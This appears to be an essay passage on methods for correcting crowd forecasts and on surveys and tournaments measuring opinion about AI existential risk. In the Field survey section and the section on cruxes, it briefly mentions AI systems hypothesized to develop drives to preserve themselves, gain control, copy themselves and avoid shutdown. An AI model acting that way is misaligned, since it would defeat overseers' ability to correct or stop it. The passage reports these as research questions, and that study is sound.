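In their model, 60% of people say yes if Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. Everyone knows these percentages but not which situation they are in. Suppose people also start out thinking the two situations are equally likely. Someone inclined to say yes then puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and so predicts that 78% will say yes. Someone inclined to say no puts it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% and predicts 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, so the method correctly chooses it. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would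 say yes against an average prediction of 77%, and the method would choose yes.

Weighting votes by confidence can't achieve the same result. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same split of votes. On both, yes voters are two-thirds sure of their answer and no voters are five-sixths sure. The right answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so any formula that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong.

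In their experiments on 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on trivia. The capitals questions suited the method unusually well, because every one asked whether a state's largest city was its capital.

Forecasts are a harder test, because nobody already knows the answer, as some people do about Harrisburg. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the method on sports and elections. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with FiveThirtyEight's statistical models for comparison.

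| Forecasts | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Same races, perfect scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
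| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable participants | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Among knowledgeable participants, the surprisingly popular answer was right on 534 of the 791 forecasts, compared with 521.5 for the majority answer (a tie counts as half). The gain was less than two percentage points, and Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Among people without special knowledge, the method did no better than a majority vote. It also got worse when restricted to people who merely rated themselves as experts on politics. Rutchick and colleagues also summarize an earlier test on football by Lee and colleagues, in which the method was less accurate than a simple majority even among self-described experts.

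The method can also treat an isolated community as a group of hidden experts. Suppose 20% of people accept a fringe claim and correctly expect 20% support, while the other 80% rarely meet believers and expect 5%. The average prediction is 8%, so the claim is surprisingly popular and the method selects it, whether or not it is true. This can't happen in the Philadelphia model, because everyone there knows how the vote would split in either situation. That assumption is hard to defend on a question such as AI risk, where many people mostly talk to others who agree with them.

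Even when the assumption holds, the method finds only the answer that best fits the available evidence. Prelec and colleagues suggest wording the question to reflect this, such as by asking whether a large rise in global temperature is more likely than not "given current evidence". They also warn that on controversial topics people may deliberately predict low support for the answer they want to win. Paying people for accurate predictions discourages this.

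### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use a similar extra question to correct numerical estimates. Each person gives an estimate and guesses the average estimate of everyone else. The simplest version of their correction, the minimal pivot, is F + (F − G), or 2F − G, where F is the average estimate and G is the average guess.

For example, suppose the engineers all read an optimistic planning document, which implies that the factory will take 20 months. Each engineer also has private experience, which on average points to the true answer of 40 months. They give the two sources equal weight, so their average estimate is 30 months.

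An engineer guessing the others' estimates knows that they have read the same document, but can't see their private experience. The engineer's best guess about what that experience suggests is their own estimate, which is 30 months for a typical engineer. A typical engineer therefore expects the others to say 25 months, halfway between the document's 20 and their own 30. The guesses are closer to the document's figure than the estimates are, and the 5-month gap between the guesses and the estimates shows which way the private information points. The minimal pivot moves the average estimate from 30 to 35 months.

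That removes only half the error. *Neutral Pivoting* proposes moving twice as far, to 3F − 2G, which gives exactly 40 in this example. The paper proves that, in a standard model of a large crowd, this is the largest correction of its type whose expected squared error never exceeds the simple average's, whatever the mix of private and shared information.

The paper also tests both versions on twelve datasets. The next table shows how much each version reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) compared with the simple average.

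| Task | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of a coin, when every judge saw some private flips | 29% | 30% |
| True-or-false trivia (five sets) | 4% to 14% | 8% to 25% |
| Prices of groceries | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in food | 5% | 9% |
| Basketball, 24 late-round games | 2% | 3% |
| Basketball, 96 first-round games | 1% | 1% |

As with the surprisingly popular answer, the gains nearly vanish on the only real forecasts, which were of basketball results. Those results depend a lot on luck, which limits how much any correction could help, but the same is true of most events people want to forecast.

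Pivoting does nothing if nobody has private information. If the engineers had known only what was in the document, they would all have estimated 20 months and guessed that the others would too. Pivoting makes the estimate worse if people misjudge each other's views. Suppose a panel's average probability for some event is 10%, and its members wrongly think their colleagues are alarmists who will average 18%. The minimal pivot then gives 2%, and the neutral pivot gives −6%, which the organizer has to round up to zero.

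### One extra question

Asking people about each other can recover information missing from their forecasts. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* with a simple case, where a quantity is the sum of several independent pieces of information. Everyone sees one common piece, and each expert also sees a private one.

Suppose three experts are estimating how many weeks late a project will be. They all know one piece of information, which adds 6 weeks. Each also knows one private piece, and these add 1, −2 and 4 weeks, so the project will be 9 weeks late. Each expert expects the pieces they can't see to add zero on average, so their forecasts are 7, 4 and 10. The organizer asks the first expert to predict the second expert's forecast. The first expert doesn't know the second's private piece, so they answer 6, the effect of the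 shared piece. Subtracting 6 from each forecast leaves 1, −2 and 4, and adding these to 6 gives the correct answer, 9.

The extra question becomes more valuable as the group grows. With 100 experts and pieces of equal typical size, even the best formula that uses only the forecasts would explain about 4% of the variation in the answer. The private pieces together make up nearly all of the total, but the common piece dominates the average because it is in every forecast.

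Real information overlaps unevenly, with some facts known to two experts and others to twenty. Frongillo and colleagues prove that one well-chosen question per expert is always enough in their model, and that with fewer questions the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the shortfall. An organizer who can ask 100 experts only 30 questions in total would lose 70% of the information in the worst case. Some of the questions would also be very hard to answer, because an expert would have to say what they expect another expert to expect of a third, and so on.

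Payment is less of a problem. The organizer can reward the first expert for accurately predicting the second expert's forecast, much as in reciprocal scoring, except that the second expert's forecast is scored against the outcome. If the question won't resolve for decades, the second expert has no incentive to forecast honestly.

### Pushing the average toward 0% or 100%

When people hold different pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, the average of their probabilities is too cautious. Moving the average toward 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, is called extremizing. The usual method is to convert the average to odds, raise the odds to a power greater than 1, and convert the result back to a probability. An average of 70% has odds of 7 to 3. Squaring these gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

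*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) explains that how far to push a combined forecast toward certainty depends on how much people's evidence overlaps. The two analysts who each gave a factory a 90% chance of opening on time had odds of 9 to 1. If they relied on the same facts, the combined odds are still 9 to 1, and any push is a mistake. If they shared no facts, the combined odds are 81 to 1, the same as squaring the original odds.

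The organizer therefore has to judge how much evidence people share. Satopää and colleagues suggest extremizing more when there are many forecasters with varied backgrounds and expert knowledge, and less when they collaborate or use the same sources. In their model, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt unless everyone has the same information. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites evidence that extremizing has improved group forecasts in practice, though the gain was small in Dana and colleagues' comparison of markets and polls.

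Most of this evidence comes from questions where 50% is a reasonable starting point. Peker and Wilkening (2025) point out in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* that pushing the average away from 50% can backfire if people share a different starting point. Suppose everyone starts at 70% because of something they have all read, and their private evidence then brings the average down to 60%. That evidence points toward "no", but squaring the odds moves the average back up to 69%, almost cancelling its effect. The same push, made away from 70% instead of 50%, moves the average down to 49%.

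Peker and Wilkening find the starting point by again asking people to guess the average forecast of the others. Someone with no private evidence should expect that average to equal the shared starting point. The organizer plots each person's guess against their own forecast, fits a line and finds the point on it where the two are equal. For example, if people who say 84% guess 72% and people who say 49% guess 67%, the line gives a starting point of 70%.

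Peker and Wilkening report that this improved calibration, meaning that events given a 70% probability, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. A 2022 draft of their paper describes the 910 tasks, which were science statements, state capitals, art prices and football trivia. None was a forecast of a future event.

### Agreement between groups that usually disagree

Loyalty may also lead people to accept an argument because their side does. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), is the largest attempt to correct for this. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

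*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the core model, which predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of ratings to be high or low.
- i_u is how generous this rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general.
- f_u · f_n is how well the note suits the rater's side.

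The system isn't given any information about which side anyone is on. It places raters and notes on a single axis by finding the positions that best explain the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the result as two camps on either side of a neutral midpoint. Whether a note appears depends only on i_n, which must reach 0.40.

Suppose two notes each get 100 ratings, 90 from one camp and 10 from the other, and a typical note gets 40% approval from each camp.

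| | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All ratings | Average of the two camps | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Note B | 74 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 82% | 81% | 0.41 |

A simple count can't tell these notes apart. The model attributes most of Note A's support to the larger camp's taste, and only Note B passes. (The last column is the camps' average minus the typical 40%. The real system also pulls every score toward zero.)

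*Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that that pull has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings that put its general helpfulness at zero, well short of the 0.40 it needs. The paper also points out that one more favorable rating from the note's own side can lower its score, because it strengthens the evidence that the note is partisan.

The published notes seem to be accurate. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and notes mostly agree with professional fact-checkers. But this doesn't show how much the selection rule contributed to their accuracy, since the unpublished notes may have been nearly as accurate.

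*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that only 11% of submitted notes are ever shown, after an average of 15.5 hours. The main objection to the method is that it filters out any truth that only one side will accept. If Note A is correct and the smaller camp rejects it out of loyalty, the public never sees it.

Rewarding people for agreeing with the result may make this worse. In September 2022, the program began to base the right to write notes on how often a person's ratings matched the final verdict. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the minority camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change, and that controversial topics received fewer notes than other topics. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between a note's fit with their side and their rating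 of it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues see this as conformity, but it could also mean that people had become fairer. The program also opened to the wider public at about the same time, so the new rule may not be the only cause.

The objection matters less for weighing evidence than for deciding which notes to publish. Suppose members of a sympathetic group would accept a conclusion 90% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false, while members of a reluctant group would accept it 30% of the time if true and 10% if false. An acceptance from the sympathetic group has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and one from the reluctant group has a likelihood ratio of 3. A refusal from the reluctant group has a likelihood ratio of 70/90, or about 0.8, which is only weak evidence against the conclusion. Agreement across groups can therefore raise a probability a lot, while its absence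 should lower it only a little.

A single poll has too few ratings to fit the full model. Its organizer can instead ask people which groups they belong to, average each group's ratings separately and take the midpoint of those averages. In the earlier example of two clusters of unequal size, this raised the effective number of voices from 2.0 to 2.8. The midpoint doesn't correct mistakes that both groups make, and it favors vague claims that nobody has a reason to reject.

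### Choosing a correction when no outcome is available

| Correction | What the organizer needs besides the votes or forecasts | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular answer | Each person's guess of how others will vote | People misjudge how common a view is, for reasons unrelated to its truth |
| Pivoting | Each person's guess of the average estimate | People have a false picture of each other |
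| Extremizing | A starting point and an estimate of how much evidence people share | People hold the same evidence, or start somewhere other than the assumed point |
| Agreement across groups | Group membership, or ratings of many other items | One side rejects a truth, or both sides share a mistake |

None of these adjustments requires the outcome of the question at hand, but extremizing depends most on outcomes from other questions. Organizers usually choose how far to extremize by testing on resolved questions, and without those they have to guess.

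The other three avoid that problem, but an organizer still can't check whether they improved a particular forecast. A correction that works on one kind of question may well fail on another. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026), 129 research teams submitted formulas for combining the forecasts of 1,182 people about economics, politics, climate and sports. No feature of the formulas consistently explained which ones were accurate. The main exception was the use of past outcomes, which helped in politics and climate but isn't possible for a forecast about a distant catastrophe.

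The choice of correction can also affect the result more than the forecasts do. Suppose a panel's average probability of a catastrophe is 5%, and its members guessed that the others would average 4%. Pivoting raises the estimate from 5% to 6% or 7%. Squaring the odds instead lowers it to 0.3%. If the panel shared a starting point of 1%, squaring the factor by which the odds rose from that point gives 22%. An organizer who publishes any of these figures should also publish the original 5%, and should choose the method before seeing the panel's answers.

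The extra question most worth asking is probably what each person thinks others will answer. It takes a few seconds and provides the data for pivoting, for finding the surprisingly popular answer and for estimating a shared starting point. It also lets the organizer check how well people know each other's views. If members of one group badly misjudge what the other group thinks, any correction that relies on their guesses is unsafe, and it is better to compare the groups' separate averages.

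## How acceptance of AI risk arguments is distributed

How much to discount a one-sided vote depends on who voted and how they formed their opinions. Members of the public give fairly high probabilities of an AI catastrophe but barely react to particular arguments. The typical AI researcher gives about 5%. People who work on preventing one often give 20% or more, and many of them belong to the same community.

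### Single arguments shown to the public

AI Impacts' survey of Americans, described in the first section, had about 570 participants over four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Each participant saw either one of the ten listed arguments or a control. The control was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but AI Impacts introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

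All eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5 for how compelling people found them. The control, an argument that AI will change music, ranked third on this measure but third from last for raising people's probability of doom, so participants don't seem to have mistaken it for a threat. They may have found it compelling because it is a good argument that AI will change music. A sincere rating can still be useless for forecasting if nobody asks participants what they think the argument is evidence for.

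The arguments that raised probabilities most were about familiar human problems becoming unmanageable: AI could give some people the power to bring about a future that others would find terrible, it could speed up and spread dangerous technologies, and events could move too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI as a rival agent, such as the second species argument, ranked next, and the appeal to expert opinion ranked last.

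This ranking is fragile because two or three different answers could reorder it. With 500 people and eleven arguments, each argument had about 45 readers. Across the largest round, 20% of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, so for a typical argument about nine readers raised their probability and seven lowered it. Even for the whole round, if people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in fifteen. The average probability rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

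The argument from expert opinion may have come last because it persuaded people to lower their estimates. Participants' own probabilities had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, well above the expert estimates of 0.4% to 5% cited in the argument, so most of those who trusted the experts should have revised theirs down.

Informed readers have a different reason to resist the argument from expert opinion. In *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, the AI researcher accepted that laypeople should consider expert opinion but thought it shouldn't do much to convince people who know enough to judge for themselves. The researcher also fully agreed with the argument about people using AI to impose their own values, one of the public's top three, and called the second-species argument "very vibe-based".

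Counterarguments had a larger effect than most of the arguments. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. In the two rounds without counterarguments, probabilities rose overall. The answer format mattered too. People who chose from buttons showing ranges gave much lower initial probabilities than people who typed a number or used a slider, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of the recorded changes may have been accidental.

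AI Impacts describes the survey as small and scrappy, without careful analysis or error checking, and found many combinations of answers hard to interpret. The survey is more useful for learning how to run such a poll than for judging which arguments are good.

Public polls that don't ask for probabilities are even harder to use. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) bases its headline on a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, which could mean a wide range of probabilities.

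### Large surveys of AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They ran the survey in October 2023, before AI systems gained most of their current abilities, but it is still a standard benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered one of the survey's questions and compares their answers with the researchers'.

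*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 1,321 researchers asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

Grace and colleagues asked about extreme outcomes in several ways. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A journalist could therefore use the same survey to report that most researchers put the risk below 10%, or that about half put it at 10% or more.

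Of the researchers surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views, which a poll asking them to choose between optimism and pessimism would not have shown.

Questions about timing were much more sensitive to wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* only by 2116, a gap of 69 years between nearly identical events. The format of the question also mattered. When asked in what year the chance of reaching the task milestone would be 50%, researchers gave answers that averaged 17 years away. When asked for the chance by fixed years, they gave answers that implied 34 years. Any estimate of the risk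 by a particular date therefore depends on these very unstable answers about timing as well as the fairly stable answers about danger.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so worried people might be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the median of 5%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Most usefully, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

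This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts produced the result. But someone who answers 5% after barely thinking about the question may just be picking a convenient small number. In the AI Impacts poll of the public, offering smaller numbers on buttons lowered people's answers, and it might lower researchers' answers too.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a newer and larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, mostly about their attitudes. According to Tech Brew (2025), they responded in the summer of 2024, and 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about equal amounts and 9% saw more risks. They were also asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?" From the answers, the team concluded in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers mostly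 aren't concerned about that threat.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 5% chance and worry most about misinformation. An open question shows what people think of unprompted, while a direct question gets a number even from people who may never have considered the subject. The number is more useful for forecasting, but the open answers suggest that little thought may lie behind it. AI Impacts also points out that only 4% of the people contacted for the newer survey responded, though it ran the older survey and so may not be impartial.

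Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. However, this result measures support for a policy, not how likely the researchers think a disaster is.

### Tools or agents

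Surveys that ask people for probabilities don't measure the beliefs behind their answers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain technical terms. Most were academics, including many who had published at a leading machine learning conference.

Field describes two viewpoints. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

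The evidence that respondents divide into two opposing viewpoints is that those who agreed with one statement from a viewpoint tended to agree with its other statements. This pattern would also appear if opinion ran smoothly from relaxed to alarmed, with most people in the middle. Among respondents, 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said people overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both, although the two statements belong to opposite viewpoints.

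Experts seem to fall into separate camps on some AI questions. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, asked 350 experts how many actors will be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. Of these, 46% expected only a few and 54% expected dozens, with few answers in between. CFR attributes this split to a single disputed premise, whether progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power.

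Field's other main finding is that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Among respondents familiar with the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. 63% of respondents had never heard of, or had only heard of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

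Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the data support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

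A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship program, and their reported averages appear to be based on only seven answers. They were far less likely than the other respondents to think the risks overstated. If they also rated their familiarity two points higher on the five-point scale, these seven people would account for more than half of the correlation.

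Field also tested whether a short reading changes people's opinions. Each participant read one of four texts, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are robust, but only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, so reading one is a poor substitute for knowing the literature.

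### Two explanations for the clusters

Sceptics often say that people worried about AI risk are a community who read the same texts and convince each other. There is good evidence that these worried people are unusual. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees' median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend, along with changes to the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 AI risk specialists, lists as a limitation that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

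If this explanation is right, a thousand concerned people may count as only a few independent opinions, for the reasons given in the section on clusters. They could still be right, because people who discover a real danger early would also form a community and share a reading list.

People concerned about AI risk say that others are unconcerned because they have never properly encountered the arguments or have reasons to dismiss them. Field's results on familiarity fit the first explanation. As for the second, academics have a professional reason to avoid speculation. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) explains that AI researchers gained a bad reputation by promising too much, so their field became cautious about predictions. Its author, an academic AI researcher, adds that some colleagues now say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon. They do accept this claim,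 but by the author's account they seem to live as before.

People also have financial reasons to play down the risk, since fear of AI could bring regulation. But critics argue that talk of extinction helps technology companies by creating hype and drawing attention away from the harm their products already do. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, which they think ChatGPT explains better. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.) They also observe that the popular objections to AI risk have had little rigorous treatment in academic journals. The arguments for taking the risk seriously are therefore more developed in the academic literature, partly because critics have mostly published in newspapers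 and on social media.

Neither explanation is complete. Researchers who have hardly thought about the subject still give a median of 5%, so membership of a worried community can't be the only source of concern. If unfamiliarity were the main source of calm, those researchers should have given lower estimates than their colleagues. Two projects described below used a better test, which is to see whether sceptics remain sceptical after studying the arguments closely.

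### Open letters

The signatures on an open letter include only people who agree with it and choose to say so. In 2023, many prominent AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2026, employees of companies developing the most advanced AI asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) put the total at more than 1,200 a day later.

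Nobody has published how many people saw the letter and declined to sign. The same number of signatures would represent about a quarter of the employees who saw it if 5,000 did, but about 2% if 50,000 did. Employees who thought the letter foolish had no way to record their disagreement.

The signatures also don't measure how likely the signers think disaster is, and signers gave different reasons for signing in their comments. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Laura Weidinger objected to a race without assurances that the technology would be safe and serve the public.

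These signers work for AI companies and could lose money if AI slows down, so their support is more surprising, and therefore stronger evidence, than support from people with nothing to lose. But they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an employee who signs after seeing the boss's name may be following the boss. A company already in the lead might also gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone.

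The letter refutes the claim that nobody who builds these systems is worried, but a hundred signatures would have been enough for that. The number of signatures is evidence of the danger itself only if it is higher than it would have been if the danger were small. A large industry probably contains a thousand people willing to sign a moderate request whether the danger is large or small.

### When the two sides argued

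The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to have the two sides exchange arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months in 2022. The organizers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

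Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group changed the other's views much. They find this puzzling on the assumption that people weighed the evidence carefully. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since the outcome of a distant forecast would not embarrass them soon.

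They offer two observations in support. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. The first pattern has an innocent explanation, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses people would forecast in the same way. The second is harder to explain innocently, and it is what we would expect of people who mostly talk to others who agree with them. Overestimating other people's forecasts would also undermine the pivoting correction from the previous section, which relies on people's guesses about each other's forecasts.

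One possible reason for the deadlock is that 169 people discussing many risks couldn't go deep enough on AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a smaller project in April and May 2023 that focused on AI. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The experts came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31.

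At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of this modest narrowing. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

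The participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. This is the best evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, but it comes from only 11 sceptics, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly with the other group.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

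The figure is small partly for a mathematical reason. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. The gap between the two sides can therefore shrink on average only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. The next table gives an invented example.

| | Chance of a positive result | Forecast today | After a positive result | After a negative result |
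|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 60% | 25% | 27% | 22% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Gap | | 24 points | 24 points | 21.5 points |

If the chance of a positive result is 40%, the midpoint, the average gap afterward is 22.5 points, about 6% smaller than today's. A positive result triples the sceptic's forecast but doesn't shrink the gap, because the concerned person's forecast also rises by two points. Individuals could therefore learn a lot even though the figure is only 5%.

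Different evidence would also sway the two groups. The sceptics would respond most to real demonstrations of AI seeking power and to the development of lethal technologies. They put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more and would respond most to news about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

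The sceptics and the concerned participants made similar forecasts on some broader questions. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the sceptics expecting this around 2450 and the concerned participants around 2045. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Many people from both groups might vote yes in a yes-or-no poll on whether AI poses a serious long-term danger.

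That vote would hide a very large disagreement about this century. A forecast of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 830, so moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. A sceptic could honestly call an argument compelling if it doubled their odds, but their forecast would rise only from 0.12% to 0.24%.

One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried over time. The institute thinks this is most likely because people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign of new evidence. Responding this way is sensible for each person, but it is also how the information cascades described earlier begin.

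## What resolved forecasts about AI progress show

Nobody can yet score a forecast about AI in 2100, but participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also made shorter-term forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI progress. The resolved AI questions, along with some newer results, show who was right about how fast AI would improve. This gives people who argue about AI risk a track record on the speed of progress, though they disagree about much more than that.

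### Both groups expected slower AI progress

The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in July 2025.

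| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 16% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 32% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 17% |

Averaging the two groups' forecasts could not have fixed this, because both groups were too low and an average lies between the numbers that go into it. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.82, the experts' 0.58 and the midpoint 0.69. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. Extremizing would have pushed the forecasts even lower, since squaring the odds turns 17% into 4%.

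The four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because better language models raise scores on all four tests. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters', which would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If a single development decided all four, the ratio could be as low as 4 to 1 (8.6% for the experts against 2.3% for the superforecasters). The institute also singled these results out as surprises, so they may not be typical of its AI questions.

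Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

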